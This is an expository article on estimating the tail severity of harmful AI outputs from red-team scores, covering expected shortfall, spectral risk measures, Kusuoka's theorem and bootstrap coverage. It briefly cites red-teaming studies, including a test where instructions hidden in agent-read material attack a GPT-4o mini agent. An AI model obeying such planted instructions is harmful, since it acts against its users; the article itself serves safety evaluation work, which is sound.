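# Estimating the Tail Severity of Harmful AI Outputs from Red-Team Samples: Expected Shortfall, Spectral Risk Measures and the Validity of Bootstrap Intervals

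## What does a red-team sample record, and why look at its tail?

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, adds that dedicated teams usually do this work with adversarial methods, and lists harmful or discriminatory outputs among the flaws they look for. The attackers may be people or other AI models.

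A red team tests a system many times and scores each output for harm, and these scores form a sample. Most scores are usually low because the system refused or gave nothing useful. The few high scores form the sample's upper tail. Estimating tail severity means using those few scores to work out how harmful the system's worst outputs are in general, including outputs the team never saw. Banks and insurers have the same problem with rare large losses, and much of the mathematics comes from them.

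### Attempts, severity scores and judges

A red-team sample is a set of attempts. Each attempt records a prompt or a whole conversation, the system's output, and a score for how harmful that output is. The person or model that assigns the score is called the judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 39 used a trained classifier as judge, 35 used a language model with written instructions, and only 13 used human annotators (some papers used more than one kind of judge).

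Most papers reduce the score to a yes or a no. The share of yeses is the attack success rate, which 66 of the 76 papers report, while 21 report some kind of graded harm score. Graded scales vary considerably. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge with a five-step scale from 0 to 1. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades AI agents, which act through tools such as email and file storage, by the worst action they carried out. Its seven levels range from no harmful effect, through irreversible damage to the user's own files and effects on other people, up to a chain of escalating harmful actions.

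Levels of this kind only give an order. The step from level 5 to level 6 may not be as large as the step from 1 to 2, but anyone who averages severity scores treats the steps as equal. Anthropic also notes, in a draft framework for its own models, that the field has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) is.

### Why the scores vary

If the same red team repeated its work, it would get different scores. It might try other prompts. The model might answer the same prompt differently, because language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The judge might also score the same output differently.

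Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how a model's own randomness affects whether it complies with harmful prompts. Larsen sent 876 such prompts to four small open models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and had a judge label every response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. Temperature changes explain part of this, but changing only the seed at temperature 1.0 changed the label for 13% to 24% of prompts. The judge also caused some of the changes. One of the models, Qwen 2.5, gave five byte-identical responses to each of 154 prompts, and the judge labeled those responses inconsistently for nine of the prompts.

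The variance of the scores, which measures how widely they spread, splits along the same lines. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses a standard identity:

total variance = variance of the prompts' average scores + average variance of the scores within a prompt

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) also measures the variance that comes from the judge. Five models answered a set of conversation questions ten times each, and the same five models scored every answer from 1 to 10. For Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, the estimated variance was 0.39 from the question, roughly zero from the sampled answer and 0.43 from the judge, with a residual of 0.83. For the much weaker Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 1.53, 0.27, 0.95 and 1.49. These are quality scores, so the sizes may not carry over to harm. For harm scores too, though, more attempts average out the random variation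 from the prompt and the sampled answer, but they don't correct for a judge that is too lenient, because the leniency affects every score.

Repeated outputs can still matter even though the figure for sampled answers is near zero, because a rare, severe answer adds little to the variance. Suppose a model's answers to some prompt score 0, except for one in 10,000 that scores 10. The variance within that prompt is about 0.01, and ten sampled answers would almost certainly all score 0.

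Judge error, however, matters most in the tail. Wan and colleagues applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3, that an automated attack had provoked. All eight agreed that 918 were harmless and 10 were successes. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had labelled harmful, so they disagreed about most of the outputs that a tail estimate depends on. On the 520 Llama 3 responses, one judge counted 1.9% successes and another 7.7%, while the human counted 5.0%. The human labels came from a single annotator, the paper's first author, and Wan and colleagues present them as a reference point rather than the truth. Agreement also depends on the subject. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found that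 six model judges were fairly consistent about violence but much less so about advice in regulated fields such as finance, where one judge called most responses unsafe and the others did not.

This problem is worse when harmful outputs are rare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected success rate as the judge's hit rate times the true rate of harm, plus the judge's false-alarm rate times the rate of harmless outputs. If 1% of outputs are truly harmful, a judge that catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones will flag about 5.9% of all outputs, and roughly 85% of those flags will be false alarms. The worst 5% of a sample scored by this judge would consist mostly of harmless outputs flagged by mistake.

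### What an average leaves out

Even with a perfect judge, the usual summaries can miss severity altogether. Consider two invented systems, each with ten attempts scored from 0 to 10:

| System | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1.6 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 10 | 1.6 |

Systems A and B have the same mean score. If any score above 0 counts as a success, they also have the same attack success rate, 40%. But A's worst output scores 4, while B produced a 10. Changing the cutoff doesn't solve the problem, because either system can look worse depending on the cutoff. If success means a score of at least 3, the rates are 40% for A and 10% for B, so A looks worse. If it means at least 5, they are 0% and 10%, so B looks worse. The cutoff also affects results from real judges. When Wan and colleagues lowered it from 5 to 3 for one judge's scores on a 1-to-5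 scale, the success rate rose from 1.3% to 4.6%.

Owiredu-Ashley reports a test in which an attack hid instructions in material that an agent running on GPT-4o mini would read. The defence marked this material off from the user's own request. With the defence on, the attack's success rate fell from 48% to 40%, but the number of episodes reaching the two worst severity levels rose from one to three, out of 50 in each condition. Counts that small could easily be chance, so they don't establish that the defence made the worst cases worse. They do show that the success rate can fall in a sample while the number of severe episodes rises. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) found a similar mismatch in larger samples, where models with nearly the same average harm score had different averages over their worst 5% of prompts.

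### The worst 5% of what?

A sample is useful only as evidence about a target quantity, a number that describes the system under a stated way of generating attempts. People treat red-team results as estimates of at least three different target quantities.

The narrowest question is how severe a model's outputs are when it receives the same prompt repeatedly. The outputs then vary only because of the model's own randomness. Angell and colleagues work in this setting, partly because thousands of repetitions can produce harmful outputs that a single try would miss.

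A broader target is severity over a population of prompts, where each attempt draws a new prompt and a new output. The analyst has to specify that population, because a different one would give a different estimate for the same model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), for example, estimates how often severe behaviour occurs under an explicit reference distribution of prompts.

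The remaining target is the severity of whatever a particular attacker produces, which depends on the attacker's skill, budget and habits. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate always describes the model together with the method of provoking it, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling plan, so changing any of these other elements changes the rate even when the model stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an earlier study that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The study's own attack had 392 responses to choose from for each prompt, while the rival had one. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 98%, so much of the gap may have come from the number of tries.

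Each of these targets has its own tail, and the tails can differ greatly. Suppose one prompt in a hundred exposes a system's only weakness. On those prompts, 2% of the outputs score 10. All other outputs score 0.

- Over repeated outputs to a weak prompt, the worst 5% consists of 10s (two parts in five) and 0s (the rest), and averages 4.
- Over the population of prompts, only one output in 5,000 scores 10, and the worst 5% averages 0.04.
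- Now take an attacker who knows a weak prompt, sends it 50 times and keeps the worst output as the result of one attempt. About 64% of such attempts score 10, so the worst 5% averages 10.

The same system gives 0.04, 4 or 10. Whoever quotes a tail severity without naming the target has left out most of the information.

### One hundred attempts

Suppose, then, that a red team has fixed its target, made 100 attempts and scored each output from 0 (harmless) to 10 (worst).

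| Severity score | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 80 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean score is only 0.76, but the worst five attempts, which make up 5% of the sample, scored 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10.

The 100 scores are draws from a distribution, which gives the probability of each score that the stated way of attacking could produce. We can observe only the draws. A quantile is a point that cuts a distribution at a given fraction. In this sample, 95 of the 100 attempts score 4 or less, so the 95% quantile is 4. This quantile marks where the tail begins, and it would still be 4 if the five attempts above it had all scored 10.

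Another 100 attempts would give a different mean and a different tail, and a confidence interval is the usual way to express this uncertainty. A statistician computes the interval from the sample by a fixed rule, designed so that the interval contains the target quantity in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The share the rule actually achieves is its coverage. If the red team repeated the exercise 1,000 times and the intervals from a rule labelled 95% contained the target in only 800 of them, the rule's coverage would be 80% and its users would be too confident. Coverage cannot be determined from a single sample, so finding it requires either a mathematical proof or a simulation from a distribution whose true tail is known.

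The bootstrap is a popular way to get such an interval without a formula. It draws 100 scores at random from the original 100, putting each one back before the next draw, so the new list may contain the 10 twice or not at all. It then computes the quantity of interest on the new list and repeats the whole procedure a few thousand times. The 95% percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results. For the mean of this sample, that is from about 0.4 to about 1.1.

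The same method works for the average of the worst 5%, and Abhishek and colleagues used bootstrap intervals for that kind of number, but the intervals may not have their stated coverage. Redrawing scores one at a time treats the attempts as independent, which is a poor assumption when attackers share templates and learn as they go. The redraws also contain only scores the team happened to find, so none will ever include a 9, because none of the 100 attempts scored 9. This hardly matters for the mean, but it might for the tail average, which depends on only five scores. If the attempt that scored 10 had scored 5 instead, the mean would have dropped by 0.05 and the average of the five highest scores by a full point.

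What do these 100 numbers justify saying about the worst 5% of the system's outputs?

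## How do expected shortfall and spectral measures summarise the worst outputs?

A simple way to summarise the worst 5% of the 100 attempts is to average them. The five highest scores are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10, which average 7.2. This is the sample's expected shortfall (ES) at a tail fraction, alpha, of 5%. A larger alpha includes milder outputs, so ES falls to 5.6 at 10% and 3.8 at 20%. At 100% it is the mean of all 100 scores, 0.76, and at 1% or below it is the highest score, 10.

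Banks long relied instead on a quantile called value at risk. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) point out in *Expected Shortfall* that value at risk gives the minimum loss in a bank's worst cases, when the more natural question is how much the bank would lose in them on average.

Averaging the top five works because 5% of 100 is a whole number. The general definition uses quantiles. Write q(u) for the u-quantile, the lowest score s such that at least a fraction u of outputs score s or less. ES is the average of q(u) over every u from 1 − alpha to 1:

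ES = (1/alpha) × ∫ q(u) du, from u = 1 − alpha to u = 1

*Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of the Expected Shortfall Risk* (Bartl and Eckstein, 2026) starts from this definition and calls the result a plug-in estimate when the sample is used in place of the unknown distribution. In our sample, q(u) takes the values 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10 on five steps of width 0.01 between u = 0.95 and u = 1, and their average is 7.2. The definition also applies when the tail includes only part of an attempt. At alpha = 2.5%, the tail holds the two highest scores and half of the third, so ES is (10 + 8 + 3.5)/2.5 = 8.6.

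### The same number as a minimum

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found another formula for ES, which does not require the quantile. With X for the severity score of a random attempt and E for the expected value:

ES = the minimum over c of c + E[max(X − c, 0)] / alpha

Here c is a trial threshold, and max(X − c, 0) is the amount by which a score exceeds it. For the 100 attempts at alpha = 5%, a few thresholds give:

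| Threshold c | Average excess over c, divided by 0.05 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 8.4 |

The minimum is ES because of how the two terms change with c. Raising c slightly increases the term c by that amount and reduces the other term by the same amount multiplied by the share of scores above c and divided by alpha. With alpha at 5%, the total falls as long as more than 5% of the scores lie above c and rises once fewer than 5% do. The total is therefore lowest where exactly 5% of scores lie above c. At that point the formula adds c to the average excess of the worst 5% over c, which gives their average score.

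In the table, the total stays at 7.2 for every c from 4 to 5 because no attempt scored between those values. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, prove that the formula holds for any distribution with a finite mean and that, when there is such a gap, the best thresholds are all the values from one end of it to the other.

The formula's original purpose was to help choose investment portfolios, where it turns a hard optimisation into a much easier one. A red team that already has its scores can calculate ES by sorting them instead. Still, because ES is the formula's minimum over all thresholds, a badly chosen threshold can overstate the sample's ES but never understate it.

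### The trap with tied scores

The 1999 paper assumed that losses vary continuously, so no single value has positive probability. Under that assumption, ES equals the mean of all losses at or above the quantile, and many people use this as the definition. Severity scores are not continuous. A judge using an eleven-point scale will give many outputs the same score, and this mean then need not equal ES.

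In our sample the 95% quantile is 4. Ten attempts scored 4 or more, and their mean is 5.6. The correct 5% ES is 7.2. The shortcut has averaged the worst 10% of attempts and labelled the result 5%. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, give an exact formula that removes the surplus. Rewritten for scores where higher is worse, with q for the quantile q(1 − alpha), it is:

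ES = (1/alpha) × { E[X, counting only scores of q or more] − q × (P(X ≥ q) − alpha) }

For the sample, this gives (0.56 − 4 × 0.05)/0.05 = 7.2. Subtracting 4 × 0.05 removes the five 4s that fall outside the worst 5%.

Averaging only the scores strictly above the quantile also gives 7.2 here, but only because exactly 5% of the attempts scored more than 4. At alpha = 7% the quantile is still 4, and the two shortcuts still give 5.6 and 7.2. The worst seven attempts are the top five and two of the 4s, so the true ES is their average, about 6.3. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that the true ES falls strictly between the two shortcuts whenever the tail includes only part of a group of tied scores and some scores lie above the tie.

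Software can hide the problem when it interpolates between neighbouring scores to compute a quantile. One common interpolation rule puts the 95% quantile of this sample at 4.05, and the mean of the scores at or above 4.05 happens to be the correct answer, 7.2. For the worst 7%, the same rule gives a quantile of 4, and averaging the scores at or above 4 gives the wrong answer.

The error is largest when zeros fill most of the sample, as they often do in red teaming. At alpha = 25% the quantile is 0 and every attempt scores at least 0, so the shortcut returns the mean of the whole sample, 0.76. The correct ES is 76/25, or 3.04. The shortcut's answer can also jump after a small change in alpha. Lowering alpha from 5% to 4.9% moves the quantile from 4 to 5 and raises the shortcut's answer from 5.6 to 7.2, but it raises ES only from 7.20 to 7.24.

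The same name can refer to different formulas. Rockafellar and Uryasev call ES conditional value at risk (CVaR), and their 2002 definition handles ties correctly. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, uses CVaR for the mean at or beyond the quantile, the version that fails when there are ties. Signs and symbols also differ. Acerbi and Tasche count profits as positive, so their worst cases are the lowest values. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's 2002 paper, alpha is the confidence level, so alpha is 95% when the tail fraction is 5%.

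### Four axioms, read for harm

In the late 1990s Philippe Artzner and three co-authors proposed four conditions that any sensible measure of financial risk should meet, and called a measure that meets them coherent. Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues (2025), in *Coherent estimation of risk measures*, restate the conditions with their financial meaning. For severity scores X and Y and a measure R, with higher scores worse, they become:

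- Monotonicity: if Y is at least as high as X in every case, then R(Y) ≥ R(X).
- Translation: R(X + m) = R(X) + m for any constant m.
- Positive scaling: R(kX) = k × R(X) for any k ≥ 0.
- Subadditivity: R(X + Y) ≤ R(X) + R(Y).

Monotonicity carries over easily to harm. If a change to a system makes some outputs worse and none better, its measured severity should not fall. Some familiar statistics break this rule, including the mean plus two standard deviations. By that measure, a system that always scores 10 for harm gets 10, while one that scores 10 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise gets 15, so the first system looks safer even though its outputs are never less harmful.

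Aichele and colleagues explain that in finance the translation axiom makes the measure a reserve, so a bank that sets aside that much cash has neutralised the risk. Cash can't offset a harmful output, so for severity scores the axiom only keeps the measure in the same units as the scores. It also implies that a judge who marks every output one point too low lowers the measure by one point. Positive scaling also concerns units. If a team converts its 0-to-10 scale to 0-to-100 by multiplying every score by ten, the measure grows tenfold and no ranking changes.

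Subadditivity is the most substantive axiom. It concerns two sources of harm whose scores are added case by case, such as two systems that run side by side in one product. Pooling their attempts into one sample would be a different operation. Acerbi and Tasche defend subadditivity with the example of a bank whose branches each hold enough capital for their own risk. Without subadditivity, the bank as a whole could still hold too little. Similarly, a company that sets a severity limit for each system would like those limits to add up to a limit on the total.

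ES satisfies the axiom. To prove this for a sample, we pair the attempts on the two systems and add the scores in each pair. The five highest sums include five scores from system X, which cannot total more than X's five highest scores. The same is true of system Y, so the average of the five highest sums is at most the ES of X plus the ES of Y.

Acerbi and Tasche say that no sensible set of axioms could allow violations of subadditivity. This is persuasive for money, because the loss on two investments is the sum of their losses, but it is less clear for harm. One system might leak a building's floor plan and another its guards' schedule, and together the leaks could be much worse than either score suggests. This wouldn't make the axiom false, but the axiom concerns the sum of the two scores, which would be the wrong description of the combined harm. The axiom also assumes that severity scores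 can be added.

### How a quantile breaks subadditivity

Suppose two independent systems each cause harm of 10 with probability 4% and no harm otherwise. Each is harmless 96% of the time, so its 95% quantile of harm is 0. A reviewer who accepts any system with a 95% quantile of 0 would pass both.

When the two are run together, the chance that neither causes harm is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%, which is below 95%. The total is 10 with probability 7.68% and 20 with probability 0.16%, so its 95% quantile is 10, even though the quantile for each alone is 0.

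Each system has a 5% ES of 8, because four-fifths of its worst 5% of cases score 10 and the rest score 0. For the total, the worst 5% consists of the 0.16% of cases that score 20 and another 4.84% that score 10. The total's ES is therefore 10.32, which is less than the sum of the two separate ES values, 8 + 8 = 16.

The tied-score shortcut also fails this test. Each system has a quantile of 0, so the mean at or above it is the overall mean, 0.4. The two means add up to 0.8, but the shortcut gives about 10.2 for the systems' total. Acerbi and Tasche make the same point with two failures that can never happen together, like two bonds that default in different circumstances.

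Aichele and colleagues note that quantiles are subadditive when the risks being summed follow a joint normal or other elliptical distribution and the tail fraction is below one half. But a distribution with most of its probability at zero and a little at high scores is very different from these.

### Giving worse outputs more weight

ES gives every output in the tail equal weight. If the worst five attempts had scored 7, 7, 7, 7 and 8, the 5% ES would still be 7.2, even though none scored 10. Someone who cares more about a 10 than about several 7s needs unequal weights.

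Spectral risk measures allow this. Acerbi defines them as weighted averages of all the quantiles:

M = ∫ w(u) q(u) du, from u = 0 to u = 1

When higher scores are worse, the weight function w must never be negative, never decrease as u rises, and integrate to 1. Acerbi proves that a measure of this form is coherent if and only if its weights meet these conditions. The mean has w = 1 everywhere, while ES has w = 0 up to 1 − alpha and w = 1/alpha beyond. A quantile puts all its weight on one point and none on anything worse, so it violates the condition that w never decreases.

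A small example with two equally likely cases shows why that rule matters. System X scores 2 in the first case and 6 in the second, while System Y scores 3 and 1, so the totals are 5 and 7. With weight 0.6 on the milder outcome and 0.4 on the worse, the measure is 3.6 for X and 1.8 for Y, which sum to 5.4, but it is 5.8 for the total. Combining the systems shifts harm from the worse outcome to the milder one, which raises the measure because the milder outcome has more weight. With the weights swapped, the measure is 6.2 for the total, below the sum of 6.6 for the separate systems.

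On a sample, a spectral measure is a weighted sum of the sorted scores, with weights that add up to 1 and never decrease towards the worst score. One example is half the 5% ES plus half the 20% ES. In a sample of 100 attempts, each of the five worst gets a weight of 0.5/5 from the 5% ES and 0.5/20 from the 20% ES, or 0.125 in all. Each of the next fifteen gets 0.025, and the remaining eighty get nothing. The five worst scores add up to 36 and the next fifteen to 40, so the measure is 0.125 × 36 + 0.025 × 40 = 5.5, halfway between the 5% ES of 7.2 and the 20% ES of 3.8. Every spectral measure is a weighted average of ES values like this one, though it may need infinitely many values of alpha.

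A smooth alternative is the exponential weight function, which Dowd, Cotter and Sorwar (2008), in *Spectral Risk Measures*, examine:

w(u) = k × e^(−k(1 − u)) / (1 − e^(−k))

A larger k concentrates the weight on worse outcomes. For the 100 attempts, the measure is about 2.8 with k = 5, 6.0 with k = 20 and 9.1 with k = 100. With k = 20, it differs between the two tails that have the same ES. Replacing the worst five scores with 7, 7, 7, 7 and 8 lowers it from 6.0 to 5.8.

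A weight function can meet Acerbi's conditions and still not behave as its user expects. Dowd and colleagues also tried w(u) = g(1 − u)^(g − 1), with g between 0 and 1, where g comes from a standard formula for risk aversion and a higher g is supposed to mean more caution. The weights satisfy all three conditions, yet a higher g shifts weight away from the worst losses. On our sample, raising g from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the measure from about 1.5 to 0.95. It is therefore safer to check the weights themselves than to rely on what a parameter is supposed to mean. Kato (2017), in *Asymptotic Analysis for Spectral Risk Measures Parameterized by Confidence Level*, adds that it remains unclear whether deriving weights from such risk-aversion formulas is valid.

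### Who chooses alpha or the weights?

According to Acerbi, any admissible weight function is legitimate on purely financial grounds, and investors choose one according to how much they dislike risk. Banks have less freedom when they calculate the capital that regulators require. Aichele and colleagues report that the Basel rules, the international standards for banks, set the tail fraction at 1% for value at risk and 2.5% for ES, although authorities rarely prescribe how to estimate either from data.

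The weights in a spectral measure express an attitude to risk. An investor chooses them for her own losses, but a developer would be choosing them for harm that falls mostly on users and strangers. This is a reason to let a regulator or another outside body set the weights, or at least to make the developer commit to them before seeing the scores.

The choice of alpha can decide which system looks safer. Suppose a second sample has 20 of 100 attempts scoring 5 and the rest scoring 0. Its ES is 5 at alphas of 5%, 10% and 20%, while ours is 7.2, 5.6 and 3.8. Our system looks worse at any alpha below 12% and better at any alpha above it, so a developer who picked alpha after seeing the scores could make either system look safer.

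Choosing alpha or a spectral weighting curve is a value judgement, but the usual summaries also depend on such judgements. Reporting the mean amounts to choosing alpha = 100%, and reporting the single worst output amounts to choosing an alpha close to zero. An attack success rate treats every output above its cutoff as equally bad. ES and spectral measures make the judgement explicit, as a number or a curve that others can see and dispute.

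Every spectral measure is a weighted average of ES values, so a system whose ES is higher at every alpha is worse under every such measure. A team can plot ES against alpha for each system and see whether the curves cross. If they don't, the choice of weights cannot change the ranking. If they cross, as they do at 12% in the example, someone has to decide how much a few very severe outputs matter compared with many moderate ones, or compute the measure under several sets of weights and report the largest value.

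## What does the Kusuoka representation add?

The largest of several spectral measures is usually not a spectral measure itself, but Kusuoka (2001), in *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures*, proved that it still obeys the axioms. He also proved the converse, that under mild conditions every coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of the scores has this form.

A risk measure is law-invariant if it depends only on how often each score occurs, as ES, spectral measures and quantiles do. A weighted mean that counts attempts about weapons twice is not law-invariant, because it changes when a score of 10 moves from a weapons prompt to a fraud prompt. It still satisfies all four coherence axioms, so coherence does not imply law invariance. Evaluators who think a 10 for weapons is worse than a 10 for fraud have to build the difference into the scores or give up law invariance.

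### The theorem and its conditions

For bounded scores, a measure R is coherent and law-invariant, and has a continuity property named after the mathematician Pierre Fatou, if and only if there is a set M such that

R(X) = sup over m in M of ∫ ES_a(X) m(da), with a running from 0 to 1

Each m in M is a probability measure on tail fractions. It divides a total weight of 1 among them, and the integral averages the ES values using those weights. At a = 0, ES means the highest possible score. The supremum (sup) is the least upper bound, and one can always choose M so that some member attains it.

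The theorem assumes bounded variables, and severity scores meet this condition because their scales have a maximum. *Statistical Estimation of Composite Risk Functionals and Risk Optimization Problems* (Dentcheva, Penev and Ruszczyński, 2015) reports that the theorem has since been extended to unbounded variables. The Fatou property means that when bounded scores converge to X, R(X) cannot exceed the value that R approaches. Jouini, Schachermayer and Touzi (2006) showed that law-invariant coherent measures have this property automatically.

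The remaining condition is that the probability space is atomless, which means that no single outcome of the underlying randomness has positive probability. A pointer spun on a dial meets this condition, because it has zero probability of stopping at any exact angle. The condition doesn't restrict the scores, so ties are allowed, even if every spin gives a score of either 0 or 10.

Without this condition, the theorem can fail. Suppose a system receives prompt A with probability 30% and prompt B with probability 70%, and nothing else is random. Let the measure be the score on prompt A alone. This measure is coherent. It is also law-invariant, because with unequal probabilities two systems can have the same distribution of scores only if they score the same on each prompt. If a system scores 0 on A and 10 on B, the measure is 0 but the mean is 7. No average of ES values can be below the mean,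 so this measure does not have the representation the theorem promises.

*Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations* (Pichler and Shapiro, 2018) analyses such cases and proves that the problem does not arise when there are n equally likely outcomes. This result covers an ordinary sample, in which every attempt counts once, but not a sample whose attempts carry unequal weights.

### Why it holds

The proof starts from an earlier theorem by Freddy Delbaen, which shows that every coherent measure with the Fatou property is a worst case over a set of weightings. For a sample, each weighting gives the attempts non-negative weights that add up to 1, and the measure is the highest weighted average severity that any weighting in the set produces.

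Suppose three attempts scored 4, 10 and 0, with weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Their weighted average is 4. If the measure is law-invariant, shuffling the scores among the attempts leaves it unchanged, so we may also shuffle the weights. The weighted average is largest when the worst output gets the largest weight and the mildest gets the smallest, for an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.2. The maximum therefore depends only on weights that rise with the score.

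A weighted average whose weights rise with severity is always a mixture of ES values. Here each of the three attempts gets at least 0.2, which amounts to a weight of 0.6 on the mean. The two worst attempts each get another 0.1, which amounts to a weight of 0.2 on their average. The worst attempt gets a further 0.2. The mixture is 0.6 × 4.67 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.2 × 10, which is again 6.2.

To get from samples to distributions, Kusuoka divides the underlying probability space into 2, 4, 8 and more pieces of equal probability, rearranges the pieces as one would rearrange attempts in a sample, and takes a limit. These divisions are always possible in an atomless space.

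The converse is easier to prove. Each mixture of ES values is subadditive, so the mixture that is largest for the total X + Y gives at most the sum of its values for X and Y. Each of those values is at most the maximum for that system, so the maximum is subadditive too.

### What it settles about rankings

Kusuoka's theorem implies that if the ES curves of two systems don't cross, no law-invariant coherent measure, spectral or not, can reverse their ranking. People who accept the axioms and law invariance then have no grounds to dispute the ranking, but they may still disagree about how severe either system is. For the 100 attempts, these measures can give anything from the mean, 0.76, to the highest score, 10.

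Kusuoka also proves that the 5% ES is the smallest law-invariant coherent measure that never falls below the 95% quantile. To see why, suppose a system scores 10 slightly more than 5% of the time and 0 otherwise. Its 95% quantile is 10, so any such measure must also equal 10. A mixture of ES values reaches 10 only if it puts all its weight on tail fractions of about 5% or less, and such a mixture can't be lower than the 5% ES.

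### One mixture or several

When M has a single member, no supremum is needed and R is a spectral measure. Its weight function w(u) is the sum of m(a)/a over all tail fractions a of at least 1 − u. For half the 5% ES plus half the 20% ES, w is 0 below u = 0.80, steps up to 0.5/0.20 = 2.5 there, and steps up by another 0.5/0.05 = 10 at u = 0.95, reaching 12.5. Multiplying the size of each step by its tail fraction recovers the mixture weights, here 2.5 × 0.20 = 0.5 and 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so two different mixtures never define the same spectral measure.

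Spectral measures are the law-invariant coherent measures that also satisfy comonotonic additivity. The scores X and Y of two systems are comonotonic if, whenever X is higher in one case than in another, Y is not lower. Comonotonic additivity requires R(X + Y) = R(X) + R(Y) for every such pair, so combining harms that peak together does not reduce their total measured risk. Kusuoka proves that a single mixture is enough to represent a measure exactly when the measure meets this condition.

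Some quite simple measures need many mixtures. One is the mean plus the average excess over the mean, where scores below the mean count as zero excess. Unlike the mean plus two standard deviations, it satisfies monotonicity. For the 100 attempts it is 0.76 + 0.608, or about 1.37. Pichler and Shapiro show that it equals the largest value, over all tail fractions k, of

(1 − k) × mean + k × ES at k

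In the sample, the maximum is at k = 20%, which is the share of attempts that scored above the mean. In a sample with a different share, a different mixture would attain the maximum.

### Two evaluators, one sample

Suppose one evaluator wants the 10% ES and another wants the average of the 5% and 20% ES. On the 100 attempts these are 5.6 and 5.5, so together they report the larger value, 5.6.

The two measures are nearly tied. The 10% ES gives each of the ten worst attempts a weight of 0.1, while the mix gives 0.125 to each of the five worst and 0.025 to each of the next fifteen. The evaluators therefore disagree most about how much weight to give the attempts ranked sixth to tenth, which all scored 4. If the judge had given just one of them a 2, the 10% ES would be 5.4 and the mix 5.45, so the mix would be the larger. The reported severity would fall only from 5.6 to 5.45, but it would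 then be based on the mix's weights. Judges often disagree about harmful outputs, so readers should not conclude much from which evaluator's measure is larger. If the two measures are exactly tied in the underlying distribution, the limit distribution of the maximum is generally not normal, and an ordinary bootstrap can fail.

The maximum has an obvious use as a safety limit. It is below the limit exactly when every evaluator's own measure is, so a system passes only if all of them would pass it. Reporting the smaller value instead would break subadditivity. Suppose a second system runs on the same 100 cases and scores 10 in the five cases where the first did worst, and 0 in the rest:

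| Measure | First system | Second system | Total of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% ES | 5.6 | 5.0 | 10.6 |
| Half-and-half mix | 5.5 | 6.25 | 11.75 |
| Larger of the two | 5.6 | 6.25 | 11.75 |
| Smaller of the two | 5.5 | 5.0 | 10.6 |

The smaller values for the separate systems add up to 10.5, less than the 10.6 for their total, which violates subadditivity. The larger values add up to 11.85, more than the 11.75 for the total. This respects subadditivity but gives a discount of 0.1 even though the two systems' worst outputs coincide. The discount appears because the larger value comes from a different evaluator's weights for each system, while the total must use a single evaluator's weights. Averaging the evaluators' weights would remove the discount, since the average is also a spectral measure (it gives 5.55 for the first system). But no evaluator would then have a veto, which was the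 reason for using the maximum.

A veto can also be abused. Adding an evaluator to the panel can never lower the maximum, and an evaluator who insists on an alpha of 1% makes the measure equal to this sample's highest score, 10. A panel, like a single developer, should therefore commit to its weights before seeing the scores.

Adding the 20% ES to this panel would not change the measure, because the 20% ES never exceeds the 10% ES. Adding an evaluator who averages the two existing sets of weights would not change it either, because an average can't exceed the larger of two numbers. Different sets of mixtures can therefore define the same measure, so the Kusuoka representation is not unique in general. Pichler and Shapiro prove that there is still a unique minimal representation, a closed set of mixtures (one that includes its own limits) that lies inside every other closed set representing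 the same measure.

For a panel of two evaluators, the test is whether one puts at least as much weight as the other on every upper tail. The half-and-half mix puts more weight than the 10% ES on the worst 5% of outputs (62.5% against 50%) but less on the worst 10% (75% against 100%). Neither dominates the other, so the panel needs both evaluators.

### Estimators that obey the axioms

A red team has only a sample of the distribution, so it needs an estimator, a rule that turns n scores into a number. Aichele and colleagues require the estimator itself to satisfy the four axioms, and they prove a finite-sample counterpart of Kusuoka's theorem. An estimator that is coherent and ignores the order of the attempts is exactly a supremum of L-estimators, which here are weighted sums of the sorted scores whose weights obey the same rules as a spectral measure's. If the estimator is also comonotonic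 additive, it is a single L-estimator with unique weights. The plug-in estimator of a law-invariant coherent measure always meets the first two conditions, as does the estimator that produced the panel's 5.6.

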